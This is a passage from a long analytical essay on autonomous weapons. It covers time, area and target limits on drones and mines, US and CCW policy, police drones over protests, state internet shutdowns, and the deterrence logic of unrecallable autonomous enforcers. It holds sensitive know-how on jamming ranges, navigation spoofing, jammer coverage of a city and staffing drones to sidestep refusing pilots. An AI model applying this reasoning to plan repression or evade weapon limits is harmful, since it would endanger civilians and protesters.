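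Requiring a positive order, as with the bombers, works better if the controller can give it before the drone comes within the jammer's range. A drone could break off unless the pilot confirms the attack 29 seconds before impact, which at 100 km/h is about 800 meters from the target. A portable jammer at the target with a radius of 300 meters cannot block that confirmation. A large station that cuts the link 2 km from the target can, and the commander then has to give up those attacks or let the drone attack without confirmation, with a greater risk that it hits an ambulance.

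## Limits on place, time and target set before launch

A commander who expects to lose contact can still decide before launch where a weapon may attack, for how long, and what kinds of object it may hit. Jamming does not remove these limits, because the weapon carries them on board. But while contact is lost, the commander cannot send the weapon any new information, so the limits have to allow for events that have not happened yet.

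### Mines and the first time limits

Long before drones existed, navies had weapons that nobody could recall. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines off the Chinese coast broke loose and drifted into fishing waters. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegates estimated that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

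The conference produced a convention that fixed when such weapons must become harmless. The limit for an unanchored contact mine is one of time, as it must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid it. The limit for an anchored mine is one of place, as it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The limit for a torpedo is one of target, as it must become harmless once it has missed its mark. The one-hour rule also restricts how far an unanchored mine can drift while dangerous, which is 2 km in a current of 2 km/h.

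A mechanism inside the mine or torpedo enforces each rule, so nobody has to remember it after launch. But under the convention, navies whose mines lacked the mechanism promised only to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline.

The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, applies the same idea to land. Some of its strictest rules cover mines scattered from a distance by artillery, rockets or aircraft, because nobody can mark each one's position. At most 10% of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction and a backup only "to the extent feasible".

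If the first mechanism fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails independently in 1%, the backup cuts the share of mines left live from one in ten to one in a thousand. A drone's designers could use the same method by pairing a software timer with a battery that runs out soon after the timer expires.

The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons. A drone that lands beside a road, loses contact and explodes by itself when a vehicle passes therefore falls awkwardly between the directive and the mine protocol. It behaves like a mine but arrives under its own power, and the protocol was written with delivery by shell or aircraft in mind.

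### Boundaries

A boundary, or geofence, is usually a list of coordinates that mark the corners of an area. Several times a second, the software draws an imaginary line from the drone's estimated position to a distant point and counts how many edges of the area the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. If it is outside, the software can disarm the warhead or turn the drone around.

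The software has to check the target's position as well as the drone's, because a drone just inside the edge of the permitted area can see and attack a truck beyond it. It can estimate the truck's position from the drone's height and the angle of the camera. It also needs a rule for a truck that drives out of the area during the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 meters, and a truck at 50 km/h travels 250 meters in that time.

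The boundary is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position. False navigation signals can shift the whole area without triggering an alarm. If a drone calculates that it is 10 km west of its true position, it will search ground 10 km east of the area its commander drew, and every check will show that it is inside.

Drift has the same effect without enemy action. Suppose a drone without satellite signals or image matching builds up a position error of 2% of the distance flown. After 200 km, the error is 4 km. If the commander drew a square 5 km on each side and the error is due east, four-fifths of the ground the drone searches lies outside the square.

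A planner can allow for position error by adding a margin around the search area. For a 5 km search square and a possible error of 4 km in any direction, the planner needs to know that a 13 km square is free of civilians. That is 169 km² to check instead of 25, almost seven times as much. If image matching held the error to 100 meters, the planner would have to check only about 27 km².

### Timers

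When a timer runs out, the weapon disarms, flies home or destroys itself. Timers don't need position data or recognition software, so they are the hardest of the three limits for an enemy to defeat, if the clock doesn't depend on satellite signals.

Choosing the right length for the timer is harder. A drone that flies 200 km at 150 km/h arrives after 80 minutes, but a 30 km/h headwind increases that to 100 minutes. A planner who wants at least 10 minutes of searching in that wind has to set the timer to 110 minutes. On a calm day, the drone has 30 minutes to search, three times as long as the planner needed. Starting the timer on arrival avoids the problem, but then the timer depends on the drone's estimate of its position.

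The information behind a launch order goes out of date while the timer runs. In the Just Security example, reconnaissance spotted the tank formation 20 minutes before the brigade launched its swarm, and the tanks had still more time to scatter during the flight. A tank moving at 30 km/h could be up to 10 km from where it was seen by the time the swarm takes off, anywhere in a circle of 314 km². After 5 minutes, the circle would be only about 20 km². The area that might contain the target grows with the square of the delay, so a late swarm needs either a much larger boundary or a new sighting.

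Civilians can also enter an area that was empty at launch. If a column of refugees turns onto a road once every ten hours on average, a drone that searches the road for 30 minutes has about a 5% chance of meeting one. The chance is about 59% for a weapon that waits there for nine hours, the Harpy's maximum.

A timer, unlike other limits, sets a known end to a drone's flight. If every drone in the air will expire within two hours, the commander can agree to a cease-fire that starts in two hours without contacting any of them. The commander couldn't promise this if the drones could wait for days.

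### Target types

The third limit is the target list, which restricts the weapon to attacking certain kinds of object. It can fail in two ways, and better software prevents only one of them.

Software can mistake one object for another, such as a tractor with a long exhaust pipe for a gun. More training data and better cameras reduce such errors. But software can also identify an object correctly and still attack the wrong people. The UAZ-452, a Soviet-designed van, carries Russian troops and also serves as a civilian ambulance, so a weapon that attacks every UAZ-452 will attack ambulances even if it never misidentifies a vehicle. Friendly forces are at risk too, since both Russia and Ukraine use the T-72 tank.

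A narrow target list helps most when it covers objects civilians have no reason to own, such as tanks and air-defense radars. Trucks, vans, motorcycles and boats are military only because of how someone is using them, which a camera seldom shows.

### How many wrong attacks to expect

A commander can combine the limits in one sum before launch:

expected wrong attacks = similar civilian vehicles per km² × area searched × error rate

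If a drone searches an area of 25 km² with 0.2 civilian trucks per km² that resemble its target, and its software would attack 5% of them (the error rate), it would make an average of 0.2 × 25 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong attacks per flight. Shrinking the search area reduces this number in proportion.

| Area searched | Similar civilian trucks inside | Wrong attacks per flight | Wrong attacks per 100 flights |
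|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 10 km² | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 4 km² | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1 km² | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 |

The sum assumes that the weapon attacks everything it misidentifies. But a single-use drone attacks only once, and it may meet a real target first. With five civilian trucks in the area, the chance that it would misidentify at least one is about 23%, so it would make at most about 0.23 wrong attacks per flight on average.

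If military trucks are spread evenly, shrinking the area also leaves fewer of them inside. Suppose there are three in the original 25 km² and the software recognizes 90% of them, so that a weapon able to attack repeatedly would make on average 2.7 right attacks and 0.25 wrong ones. Cutting the area to 4 km² leaves 0.43 right attacks and 0.04 wrong ones, almost exactly the same ratio, so the commander has reduced the harm only by making fewer attacks of both kinds. But if reconnaissance has found all three trucks in one corner, a 4 km² area around them keeps the 2.7 right attacks while wrong ones fall to 0.04. The ratio then improves about sixfold because of the reconnaissance.

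The error rate is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Engineers measure it on test images, where a 5% error usually means that the software confused two different kinds of truck. If one civilian truck in ten is the same model that the army drives, the software will correctly recognize the model in 90% of those cases and attack. Wrong attacks at 25 km² then rise from 0.25 to about 0.68 per flight. The density of civilian trucks also varies by hour and season, so last month's figure may be several times too high or too low during the harvest.

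For a weapon that waits in one place, the expected number of wrong attacks grows with waiting time instead of search area. If six similar civilian trucks an hour pass a drone beside a road and the error rate is again 5%, the expected number is 0.05 after ten minutes and 2.7 after nine hours. A single-use drone, however, could attack only once.

### Who can change the limits

A limit restrains the machine for as long as nobody changes it, so it matters who can.

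| Where the limit is | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A battery that lasts 20 minutes | Engineers, by rebuilding the drone |
| Locked software | A largest permitted search area, signed by headquarters | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Mission settings | The search area and timer for one flight | The crew or planner, before each launch |
| Orders | A rule that an operator confirms each attack | The commander or minister, at any time |

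Mission settings constrain only the drone, since its crew can expand the permitted area from 4 km² in the morning to 400 km² in the afternoon. Locked software also constrains the crew, but headquarters can still change it. A small battery limits everyone until somebody builds a different drone, so physical limits are the most credible to outsiders and the least convenient for the owner.

The Chinese manufacturer DJI has shown that software limits can change quickly while the aircraft stay the same. In 2017 it blocked its consumer drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using them as weapons, and sellers were soon offering ways around such blocks. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

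The US Department of Defense requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, target sets or operating environments change so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The review takes place before development and again before fielding. An officer could not, for example, add trucks to the target list of a weapon approved only against radars without a new review. The rule does not apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review or those for which the deputy secretary waives the review.

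Congress requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 also includes a provision on waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Lawmakers can object once they are notified, but the notice does not reverse a change the secretary has already made.

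### The American rule on time and area

American policy ties limits on time and area to the commander's intentions rather than to a fixed number of hours or square kilometers. The Department of Defense requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within those limits, or will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The tests have to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, so a weapon that stays inside its boundary only until someone sends it false navigation signals should fail.

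The rule covers a weapon that strays from its orders, but not a commander who orders a nine-hour search of a whole province, because the weapon would then be doing what he intended. For that case, the directive relies on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the duty to use appropriate care. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

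The directive also calls for monitoring, to find out when a change in the weapon or its surroundings requires new tests. In practice this may be patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But without monitoring, a rise in a weapon's error rate from, say, 5% in testing to 15% in the field would go unnoticed.

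In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the 2023 rule, but no text of the update was publicly known by late November, so the rule still stands. The memorandum does not mention limits on time or area. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for an end to unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the update has to fit both aims.

The Pentagon is moving to field autonomous systems faster. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office had already published his warning against shortening the time for testing. His concern applies directly to the time-and-area rule, which has little force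 without the tests that back it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write part of the policy into law. Its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes the bill, a defense secretary could rewrite the directive but could not drop that standard, though neither phrase would limit the size of a weapon's search area.

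### What the Red Cross proposes

In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits that would also bind the controller. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature and only where civilians are absent. The ICRC would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off.

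Some existing weapons would probably meet these conditions. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles fires for a few seconds, within a few kilometers, at objects no civilian owns, and its crew is beside it. A drone that hunts for supply trucks would not meet them, because a truck is a military target only when it is used for military purposes. The Harpy meets the condition on targets, since an air-defense radar is military by nature, but a nine-hour wait out of contact would be hard to reconcile with the other conditions. A drone whose pilot locks it on to a soldier falls outside the ban, because the ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

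One reason for the ban on targeting people is that a target type doesn't always show whether a person may lawfully be attacked. The law protects a soldier from the moment he is wounded or surrenders, but he looks much like one who is still fighting. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, raised a different objection, the "fundamental ethical concern" of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. A lower error rate would partly answer the first objection but not the second.

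Requiring supervision and a way to switch the weapon off also conflicts with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to let weapons operate when their radio links are jammed. Under jamming, a commander could meet the requirement only by not launching the weapon or by controlling it by cable.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts by the group's chair kept those limits and added self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms, much as the 1996 protocol does for mines. The drafts left the size of each limit to the state using the weapon, so a binding version would still depend on how honestly each army judged what was necessary.

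The CCW's review conference, held every five years, took up the subject from November 16, 2026. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five more years of work toward a non-binding instrument. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that collects press reports, the conference ended on November 21 with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years, wording chosen because some countries rejected "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the result should be binding.

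Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision despite that vote. Diplomats blamed Russia for procedural objections that led the chair to call off some formal sessions.

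Governments that oppose a binding treaty, including the United States, Russia and Israel, have serious arguments. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. A fixed limit also suits some places badly, since a 25 km² search area is dangerously large over a town but needlessly small over open ocean. Verification is an even harder problem, because an inspector can measure a drone's fuel tank but cannot know which timer the next software update will set. An army that complies could therefore end up bound by limits its enemy ignores.

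Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. Their best argument is that national policy can change overnight, as could happen at any time with the American update, and that the people who set the limits can also waive them. Existing law requires a commander to take precautions but gives little guidance on how old his judgment may be when a weapon he cannot reach acts on it. Compliance would also be easier to verify if the rules covered hardware. For example, a treaty could require a battery that runs out within a set time, as the mines protocol effectively already does.

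Frustrated governments might next do what governments did about mines in the 1990s. Many thought the 1996 protocol on mines too weak, so Canada invited them to negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could block a text. In 1997 they agreed on a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia.

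## Whether weak links matter when a state polices its own people

Armies are pushed toward autonomy because their enemies can jam the links to their drones. Police flying drones over their own capital seldom face jamming, so they can keep a pilot in control of each drone and call it back at any time. On this argument, weak links matter little in domestic repression, and a ruler need not accept the errors of software that chooses whom to attack.

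### Why police can keep the link

A government decides who may transmit on which frequency. It can reserve a band for police drones and send officers after anyone else who uses it. It also owns or licenses the mobile networks. In Iran, the state controls all major telecom operators in one way or another, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), a technical study of censorship. When mobile internet failed in parts of Moscow in March 2026, three operators blamed "external restrictions", and industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the authorities had ordered the limits (The Moscow Times, 2026).

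Police also fly their drones over short distances. Suppose a pilot stands 500 meters from a drone that hovers 100 meters above a crowd, and a protester directly below it switches on a jammer as strong as the pilot's 1-watt transmitter. The noise at the drone is 25 times as strong as the pilot's signal, a ratio that the receivers assumed earlier can tolerate. A 10-watt jammer raises the ratio to 250 and breaks the link, but the police can restore it with a 10-watt transmitter. They can also trace the jammer by its signal and arrest whoever is carrying it.

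Police save little money by avoiding autonomy, since a terminal guidance module costs $50 to $100. The greater benefit is fewer mistakes, such as attacks on bystanders or on their own plainclothes officers. Police also want live pictures, which a drone can't send when it is out of contact.

### Drones over crowds

On November 28, 2026, Albanian police apparently dropped tear gas from drones onto people in Tirana who were demanding that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026) describes several videos of it, but UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) noted that no official had confirmed the use of drones. The Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* mentions tear gas and water cannons but no drones.

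French police used drones to disperse a demonstration after its official end, according to Vedomosti's *Полиция Франции использует беспилотники против участников демонстраций* (2026). In August, Turkish police used drones with loudspeakers to break up groups of people drinking in public, according to Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026). During youth protests in New Delhi in 2026, police fed drone video into a facial recognition system and detained organizers, often before a demonstration formed, according to Defence24's *Drones, AI and troops in New Delhi*.

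In January, Iranian police circulated a video of drones hovering at apartment windows to find people who were chanting slogans indoors. Officers then put warning stickers on doors and arrested some residents, according to a CNN report relayed in Stephen N R's *Drones, automation and speed*. A human rights group also reported surveillance drones over protest sites. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, doubted that Iran would use drones for direct strikes but thought the drones might help position snipers, according to Fox News' *Iran's 'distinctive' drone deployment sees death toll soar amid violent protests* (2026).

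Armies have done the same for years. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border fence in 2018.

These reports all describe drones with cameras, loudspeakers or gas, and none describes a drone that picked its own target. The facial recognition in New Delhi depends on the link, because the matching system works on video that the drones send back. This is fairly good evidence that remote control is enough for policing today, though police who used more autonomous drones would have little reason to publicize it.

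Law can restrain police drones more than radio interference does. A 2021 California law requires local bodies to approve "military equipment", including drones, in public. At a San Francisco hearing in October 2026, residents demanded a warrant requirement and asked the city to cancel its contract with the drone maker Skydio, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). The draft policy barred police from tracking activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protest. The commissioners advanced the draft without a warrant requirement.

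### Lasers and thrown objects

Protesters can sometimes stop a drone without interfering with its control link. A video from Santiago, Chile, in November 2019 shows dozens of green laser pointers aimed at a police drone, which wobbles and sinks. The video doesn't show whether the lasers disabled the drone's sensors or the pilot, unable to see, chose to land. Protesters in Hong Kong had used lasers that summer to keep police and cameras from recording faces, and they sawed down "smart" lampposts that they suspected of spying on them.

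Protesters in Tirana brought down at least one drone on November 28 and smashed it in the street. At an earlier protest outside the prime minister's office, demonstrators brought down a drone monitoring them, and police responded with tear gas and an irritant spray, according to Radio Nacional's *Protestuesit rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, hidhet gaz lotsjellës dhe ujë me piper*.

The accounts from these cities describe attacks on the drones or on cameras. Onboard autonomy would be a poor defense against them, because a laser disrupts a drone that steers by its camera more than one whose pilot can back it away by feel. Police can instead send another drone or fly higher, although gas dropped from a greater height drifts more. The best-known successes of protesters against drones therefore give a ruler little reason to replace remote control.

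### When the state cuts its own networks

A government that controls the networks can shut them down, but its own officials may depend on them. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that monitors outages, covers four Iranian shutdowns. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measures the two 2026 shutdowns in more detail. The table adds Moscow's mobile shutdown of March 2026.

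| Shutdown | Length | What the state cut | Effect on the state's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, November 2019 | About 4½ days | Nearly all access to the global internet | Domestic network mostly stayed up |
| Iran, September 2022 | About 100 hours, at night | Mobile networks only | Fixed lines kept working |
| Iran, June 2025 | 4 days | Global internet, except for approved users | Domestic network and privileged SIM cards stayed up |
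| Iran, January 2026 | 17 days | Global internet; about 3% of the usual response to outside probes remained | Domestic network and privileged SIM cards failed |
| Iran, March–May 2026 | 86 days | Global internet; about 1% of the usual computers remained visible from abroad | Not measured |
| Moscow, March 2026 | Nearly three weeks | Mobile internet in parts of the city | Presidential staff switched to landlines |

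Iran's January 2026 shutdown did the most documented damage to the government that ordered it. Internet governance researchers Esfandiari and Payande write in an opinion article, *The Sovereignty Paradox*, that one-time passwords stopped arriving, which locked people out of banking and government websites, and that cash machines, land registries and health systems failed. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) estimates the loss at 5 trillion tomans a day, or about 85 trillion over 17 days. IODA cites Project Ainita, an internet freedom group, which judged that the authorities appeared to have rushed.

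It is unclear how far the domestic network failed. Filterwatch writes that the state shut it down, but also that domestic infrastructure stayed up and carried a messaging app for hundreds of thousands of people. Both statements can be true if parts of the network failed for part of the time. IODA and the two researchers could not settle this because they measured only connections between Iran and the outside world.

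Iran nevertheless shut down the internet again five weeks later, for five times as long, so the government evidently considered the cost of the first shutdown bearable. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the networks that remained reachable behind Iran's central gateway included the state backbone and the core of a mobile network. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a cheaper method in which authorities degrade connections unevenly, so that basic services keep working but protesters lose contact with one another.

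Russia has often shut down mobile internet, and in many regions at once. By March 2026, restrictions applied daily in an average of 63 regions, according to a monitoring group cited by The Moscow Times. A monitoring project counted 11,900 shutdowns in 2025 (Goble, 2026, *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*). Top10VPN, a research group, estimated that the year's shutdowns totaled 37,166 hours and cost $11.9 billion, or about $320,000 an hour. Shutdowns in 40 regions during the May holidays disrupted the Central Bank's payment system, The Insider reported. Mobile internet carries 50 to 70% of the country's data, according to *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research center OSW.

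Moscow's shutdown in March cost businesses up to 1 billion rubles a day, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). The Moscow Times (2026) gave a consistent estimate of 3 to 5 billion rubles for the first five days. The shutdown also provoked a protest, the kind of event that police drones watch. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that police detained at least 14 people in Moscow on March 29 at a peaceful protest against the restrictions.

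Russian officials say the mobile network shutdowns keep Ukraine from using those networks to navigate drones, as the pilots in Operation Spiderweb did. Experts say attacks have not fallen, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Some regions lost service without ever declaring a drone threat, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported, so the authorities probably had other motives as well.

Whether a network shutdown hampers police drones depends on how they connect. A drone with its own radio link to a nearby pilot is unaffected. A drone flown over the mobile network from a distant control room loses contact unless the mobile operator exempts its SIM card, and in Iran in January even exempted cards failed. This is an inference from how the networks behaved, since no public account describes a police drone losing contact this way. Police can avoid the problem cheaply by equipping their drones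 with a second, dedicated radio.

### Satellite internet

About 50,000 Starlink terminals may have been smuggled into Iran, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *War reporting during a blackout*. In January the terminals let people report killings that the government was trying to hide. But jamming disrupted more than 80% of Starlink traffic within hours, according to Ynet's *Iran uses military jamming to block Starlink, tightening grip on internet access*, and within days the traffic had slowed to a trickle.

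Jamming satellite internet is easier in a city than across a country. If one jammer covers 20 square kilometers, like those Russia reportedly placed along its supply routes, about 37 could cover Tehran's roughly 730 square kilometers, or somewhat more allowing for overlap. Covering all of Iran would take over 80,000. An expert quoted by Firstpost, an Indian news site, said a whole country would take thousands. But satellite connections survived in Iran's big cities, probably because most of the terminals were there. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) reports that the massive scale of repression in smaller cities, which had little access to Starlink, remained almost completely undocumented.

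Satellite internet therefore weakens the government's control over what outsiders learn but does not affect its drone links. But Iran may have jammed GPS to cut off Starlink terminals, which use it to find their satellites. Small quadcopters also rely on GPS to hold their position and return home, so police who jam it over a neighborhood make it harder to fly their own drones there. Nobody has documented this effect in Iran. A pilot with a working video link can usually steer by eye without GPS, which is another advantage of remote control over programmed flight.

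### Hackers in the cameras and databases

Hackers have had more success breaking into the computers that states use for repression than into the radio links. In August 2021, a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali released surveillance footage from inside Evin prison in Tehran that showed guards beating prisoners. The head of Iran's prison service apologized, which makes the footage hard to dismiss. The same year, the Belarusian Cyber-Partisans broke into interior ministry systems. By their own account, they took passport data, recordings of tapped phone calls and video from police drones. Former police officers who opposed President Lukashenko helped them.

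Neither group is known to have flown a police drone. But if a department steers its drones from a central control room, someone who breaks into that room's computers may be able to take over the drones, as a hijacker of the radio link can. Encrypting the link would not prevent this, as the section on hijacking explained.

Autonomy does not solve this problem, since hackers who alter a face database mislead an autonomous drone as easily as a human pilot. If they added the interior minister's face to a list of wanted protesters, an officer would probably recognize him and notice the mistake, while software would search for him.

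### Opponents with drones of their own

The argument that links matter little at home assumes that only the state has military equipment, but its opponents can acquire some too, as they did in Myanmar. After the army seized power there in 2021, resistance groups converted commercial drones into bombers and built their own. In April 2024 they sent about 30 drones toward military sites in Naypyidaw, the capital, and the army said it shot several down. The army has since acquired many more drones and jammers and recovered some lost ground, and some resistance units have reportedly obtained jammers as well. The army's pilots now face the same problems as pilots in Ukraine, on a smaller scale.

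Criminal groups are also arming themselves with drones. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and August 21, 2026, according to Amaya in the CNN report *Haiti among nations using drones for organised*. That is about 24 a month in that period, up from about 2 a month before. In October 2025 a drone dropped a bomb on police raiding favelas in Rio de Janeiro. Many of the attacks ACLED counted targeted rival gangs, though, and the count doesn't cover how often gangs jam police drones.

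A ruler facing an armed rebellion has the same reason as an army to want onboard autonomy, but a ruler facing unarmed crowds doesn't. Most protests are unarmed, including the very large ones in Iran.

### When the opponent already runs the network

A ruler's rivals may also be inside the regime, in the ministry that assigns frequencies, the telecom company or the army's signals units. Control of the airwaves does not protect the ruler from these rivals, because they exercise that control.

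In August 1991, the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, among them the head of the KGB, cut the telephone lines to his holiday house in Crimea. They also cut the link used by the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase. The KGB ran the lines, so the plotters didn't have to jam or hack anything. In Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster and attacked a satellite station, but the mobile networks kept working. President Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and urged people to take to the streets.

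Those cases concern telephones and television, so applying them to drones is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Whoever runs the network that police drones use can cut off their communications, and can also command them if they hold the drones' keys. Such a faction would face few obstacles in Iran, where one main carrier handles foreign traffic. Esfandiari and Payande write that the Supreme National Security Council ordered the January shutdown directly and sidelined the communications ministry, so a handful of people could decide who stayed connected.

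A ruler can divide control between two rival services, such as the police and a presidential guard. If each has a 10% chance of joining a plot, independently of the other, the chance that both join is 1%, and the chance that at least one does is 19%.

| Arrangement | Chance that plotters can command the drones | Chance that plotters can cut the ruler off |
|---|---|---|
| Either service's order is enough | 19% | 1% |
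| Both services must agree | 1% | 19% |
| One service controls everything | 10% | 10% |

The choice is again the always/never dilemma. The numbers are optimistic because plots spread from one service to another. A service that expects the other to defect has a reason to join the plot early.

Onboard autonomy looks more useful against a hostile faction than against protesters, since a drone that needs no network keeps working when the faction shuts the network down. But a faction that controls the workshop could take over the whole fleet before launch, and the ruler could not recall it.

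### Pilots and technicians who refuse

Even with a perfect radio link, a remotely controlled drone depends on a pilot, who may not want to fire on a crowd. A ruler may therefore want autonomous drones however reliable the link is.

There is no well-documented public case of a drone crew refusing orders against protesters, so the idea that a state might choose onboard autonomy to prevent such refusals rests on reasoning and on cases from other jobs. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the government imprisoned him and sent the army in anyway. In August 2020, staff at Belarusian state television walked out over election fraud and police violence, and Lukashenko brought in Russians to replace them. Daniel Hale, a former American intelligence analyst, leaked classified documents about US drone strikes to a journalist and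 was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

Iran in January 2026 is a strong case against this motive. The Center for Human Rights in Iran found that the Basij militia and the Revolutionary Guards played the main role in the killings, and eyewitnesses described snipers and heavy machine guns. A ruler with such forces is unlikely to run short of willing pilots. Remote control can also make recruitment easier, because a pilot in another city or a hired foreigner has no neighbors in the crowd. But the Iranian government seems to worry about technicians' loyalty. Filterwatch reports that the government replaced civilian telecom managers with people from the defense sector.

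The number of people a ruler needs depends on how much of the flying the software does. Suppose police want 50 drones over a city around the clock. With one pilot for each drone, three shifts a day and five-day weeks, they need about 210 pilots. If a fifth of them refuse, about 10 drones stay on the ground. If one person can supervise 20 drones, as in the Turkish swarm test, they need 3 supervisors at a time and about 13 in all on the same schedule.

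A ruler can find 13 loyal people far more easily than 210, and the supervisors can still recall every drone. Most of the gain therefore comes from software that flies the drones. Letting drones choose whom to attack without supervision would remove only the last 13 people, and the ruler would lose the ability to recall the drones. That step makes sense mainly for a ruler who trusts none of the 13, or who wants the threat to remain even if he is gone, which the next section discusses.

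Both remotely piloted and autonomous drones need technicians to change batteries, repair rotors and load the gas or ammunition, so a strike by mechanics would ground either kind. With autonomy, the engineers who write the software gain the most power. A pilot who objects can spare the people one drone is targeting, but an engineer could quietly raise the threshold for attack in every drone at once, or leak the target list to the people on it.

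## How fully autonomous enforcers would bind the ruler who sends them

A ruler who trusts none of his drone supervisors could replace them with armed machines that follow preloaded standing orders, such as to fire on anyone in the capital's main square after nine in the evening. He would build the machines without radio receivers so that nobody could call them back. There is no public evidence that any government has such a force, so we can only reason about how it would affect its owner, mostly from older work on threats and dictatorship.

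### Why a ruler might want to lose control

Giving up a choice can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. At a price of $19,000, the house would cost him $24,000, so he would walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a threat or promise believable by removing the power to go back on it.

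A threat needs a binding device when carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. This is often true of a ruler who threatens to shoot protesters. Once the crowd has gathered, shooting may bring strikes, sanctions or a mutiny, while letting people shout for an evening may do him little harm. Protesters who work this out will ignore the threat. One of Schelling's remedies is to send an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. An enforcer without a receiver is an extreme case.

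Suppose protesting is worth g to someone and the punishment would cost him P. Let d be the chance of punishment if he protests and e the chance if he obeys the rule. The threat keeps him at home if:

(d − e) × P > g

If the ruler carries out his threats half the time and his soldiers obey 60% of the time, the chance d that a protester is punished is 30%. If no one is punished by mistake, deterring protest then takes a punishment more than 3.3 times as bad as protesting is good. If autonomous enforcers punished 90% of protesters, just over 1.1 times would be enough. Schelling wrote that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," so a ruler might hope that his machines would never have to fire.

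Mistakes weaken the threat because they punish people for obeying. If the software also attacked 60% of those who followed the rule, breaking it would raise the risk of attack by only 30 percentage points, and the machines would deter no better than the soldiers. An error rate that high is unlikely, but even a lower one would reduce deterrence.

### Kahn's published criminal code

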